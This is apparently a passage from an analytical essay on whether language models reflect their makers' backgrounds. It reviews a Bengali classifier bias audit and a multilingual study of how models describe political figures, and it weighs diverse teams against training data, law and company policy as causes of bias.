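Most of the models were consistently skewed. In each category, more models favoured the group to which most of the datasets' makers belonged:

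| Category | Models favouring each group |
|---|---|
| Gender | 61% men, 24% women |
| Religion | 61% Muslims, 24% Hindus |
| Nationality | 50% Bangladeshis, 26% Indians |

Das and colleagues then surveyed the makers and got replies for 12 datasets. They tested whether the direction of a model's bias was related to the maker's background, and concluded that there was no significant evidence of a link (p = 0.77 for gender, 0.27 for religion and 1.0 for nationality).

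The survey had little chance of finding such a link. All 12 datasets came from Bangladeshis, so there was no other nationality to compare and the p-value of 1.0 is meaningless. The test for religion compared 11 datasets from Muslims with one from a group that included both Muslims and agnostics. None came from Hindus.

Only gender allowed a real comparison, between three datasets made by women and nine made by men. Three of the six models trained on the women's datasets favoured men, compared with 12 of the 18 trained on the men's. The study had too few datasets to detect even a large difference. If all three of the women's datasets had led to a bias towards women, and only three of the men's had, an exact test on the 12 datasets would still have given a p-value of 0.18.

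The overall lean towards Muslims and Bangladeshis could reflect the makers' backgrounds. It could also have arisen without their influence if the text they collected was already skewed, which is possible because much of it came from news sites, shops and social media. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same unlabelled sentences to Hindu and Muslim raters from both countries and train a model on each group's labels.

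With two of the datasets, the finished classifier favoured women when its base model was mBERT and men when it was BanglaBERT. This is further evidence that a base model can affect a classifier even when the fine-tuning data stays the same.

Das and colleagues report that BanglaBERT generally led to less biased models. Across the three categories, 15 of its 57 results showed little or no consistent bias, compared with 6 of 57 for mBERT. BanglaBERT didn't always reduce the size of the gaps, though. With one dataset, switching to it cut the paper's measure of the gender gap from 147 to 80 but raised the measure of the religion gap from 105 to 180. A company that wants a Bengali classifier has some reason to start from the specialised model but would still have to test the result.

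### Political figures in six languages

The best-known evidence that models resemble their makers comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They used simple prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" because people ask models questions like this more often than they give them political questionnaires. The same model then read each description in a new conversation and rated the writer's attitude to the person, from very negative to very positive.

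The researchers labelled each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each position. Models from different regions favoured different kinds of people. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more positive ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

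Both the company's country and the language change in that comparison. Language had a strong effect by itself. The main pattern in the ratings, which accounts for 54.7% of their variation, runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, with answers in English, French and Spanish towards the progressive end. A model has the same makers in every language, so their identity can't directly explain why it describes a politician differently in Russian and in French. Differences in the text available in each language are a likelier reason.

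Buyl and colleagues still found regional differences after averaging across languages, so they argue that design choices matter as well as the text available in each language. This is plausible, but some regions had very few models. The Arab countries, which stood out most, had only two, with 9 and 30 billion parameters, while many Western models were far larger. Each model also rated its own descriptions, which adds some uncertainty because two models could write equally favourable descriptions but rate them differently.

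Silma, one of the two Arab models, shows that a model's country may reveal little about who made it. A Saudi company built it on Gemma, Google's open-weight model. Yet in Buyl and colleagues' chart, Silma sits at the conservative end, far from Google's own Gemini. They didn't test Gemma, so how far the adaptation moved Silma is unknown, but the team that trained the original weights doesn't fully determine a model's outputs.

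Press coverage again made the causal claim stronger. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) wrote that models tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. The researchers, however, state that they did not aim to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they design their models.

### Why a company's country is a poor measure of its staff

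Comparing models by region can't show why they differ, because several possible causes change with the region. A Chinese company has mostly Chinese staff, and it is also likely to train on more Chinese text, follow Chinese law and sell to Chinese customers. If Chinese models scored 10 points higher than American ones on some measure, the developers' views might account for all 10 points, or the law might account for 7 and the text for 3. Asking the models about more politicians wouldn't show which explanation is right.

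National law can't explain differences between models from companies in the same country, and nationality is a less likely explanation. Among the American models, outputs from Google's Gemini were more positive about figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while those from xAI's Grok were more positive about figures associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, outputs from Alibaba's Qwen were more positive about figures associated with disadvantaged groups, and those from Baidu's model about figures associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one, in which case the difference would come from the employer's aims.

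Even so, a company can't be placed accurately on a single political scale. Qwen looks international in its descriptions of politicians, yet it had by far the strongest preference for China in the conflicts Bladon and Bent used. The two studies used different sizes of Qwen 2.5 and different questions.

Comparing a company's models from before and after a change in the law, while its staff stayed much the same, would help to isolate the law's effect. In Pan and Xu's study, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules had a low refusal rate, which is only weak evidence of such an effect. It is easier to test the effect of data by retraining a model on new data, starting from its original weights. Nous Research's retraining of Qwen shows that new data can change a model's political answers, but it doesn't show why Alibaba chose its data.

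### The case for diverse teams

The best argument for diverse teams is that they can notice problems other teams would miss. Someone who doesn't know that *pani* and *jol* are both ordinary Bengali words for water would be unlikely to test whether a model treats them differently. Two of the three researchers behind the Bengali audit grew up in Bengali communities, one in Bangladesh and one in India.

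A company can hire consultants for this, but they usually answer only the questions the team thought to ask. A colleague who helps choose the data can object before pretraining, when a change is still fairly easy. This matters especially for an open-weight model, because the maker can't recall it once it's released.

On this view, the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues tested the wrong stage. It tested whether women write fairer code when somebody else has chosen the data and the goal, while a diverse team would help by choosing better data and goals. Their finding about correlated errors also supports diversity directly, at least for accuracy. If people with similar backgrounds overlook the same things, adding someone different helps more than adding another similar person.

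This argument depends on what the people building a model know and whether they have the authority to act on it. Demographics are an imperfect guide to both. For example, a woman from a wealthy part of Dhaka may know much less about how rural Hindus in West Bengal write than a Bangladeshi man who has studied dialects.

### The case that data and rules matter more

The opposing argument starts with the only randomised evidence, in which the data mattered most and the engineers' demographics made no detectable difference to bias. The argument also fits how large models are made, since teams everywhere draw on much the same web text and many use similar filters. A filter that treats Wikipedia as the standard of good writing will favour text that resembles Wikipedia, whether a man or a woman runs it.

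Employers and governments can also overrule a diverse team's preferences. Baidu's chatbot would have to follow Chinese content rules no matter whom Baidu hired to build it. A rater in Nairobi who follows a guide written in San Francisco is mostly applying the judgement of the company that wrote it, and hiring more raters in Nairobi won't change the guide. A company could even use a diverse team as evidence of fairness while leaving a skewed dataset unchanged.

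The weakness in this argument is that people choose the data and write the rules. Tracing a bias to the data explains how it got into the model, but not why nobody replaced the data. The randomised experiment can't explain that either, because the researchers chose the data themselves.

Law and company policy are a much stronger explanation for political censorship than the make-up of the team, because individual developers have little freedom to decide otherwise. The argument that diverse teams matter is more convincing for gaps such as an unfamiliar dialect, which no law or business plan requires and which may persist only because nobody noticed them. This is a judgement about plausible mechanisms, as no published experiment has varied the make-up of a team and measured the language model it produced.

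Such an experiment would be feasible with small models. Researchers could recruit several dozen small teams, randomly making some uniform in background and others mixed, and give each the same pretrained model and budget. The teams would choose their own post-training data, write their own rater guides and decide which tests to run. The researchers would compare the resulting models on matched pairs that none of the teams had seen. They could also give half the teams an employer's brief that conflicts with fairness, such as a demand to finish in a week, to measure how much a diverse team can achieve under those instructions.
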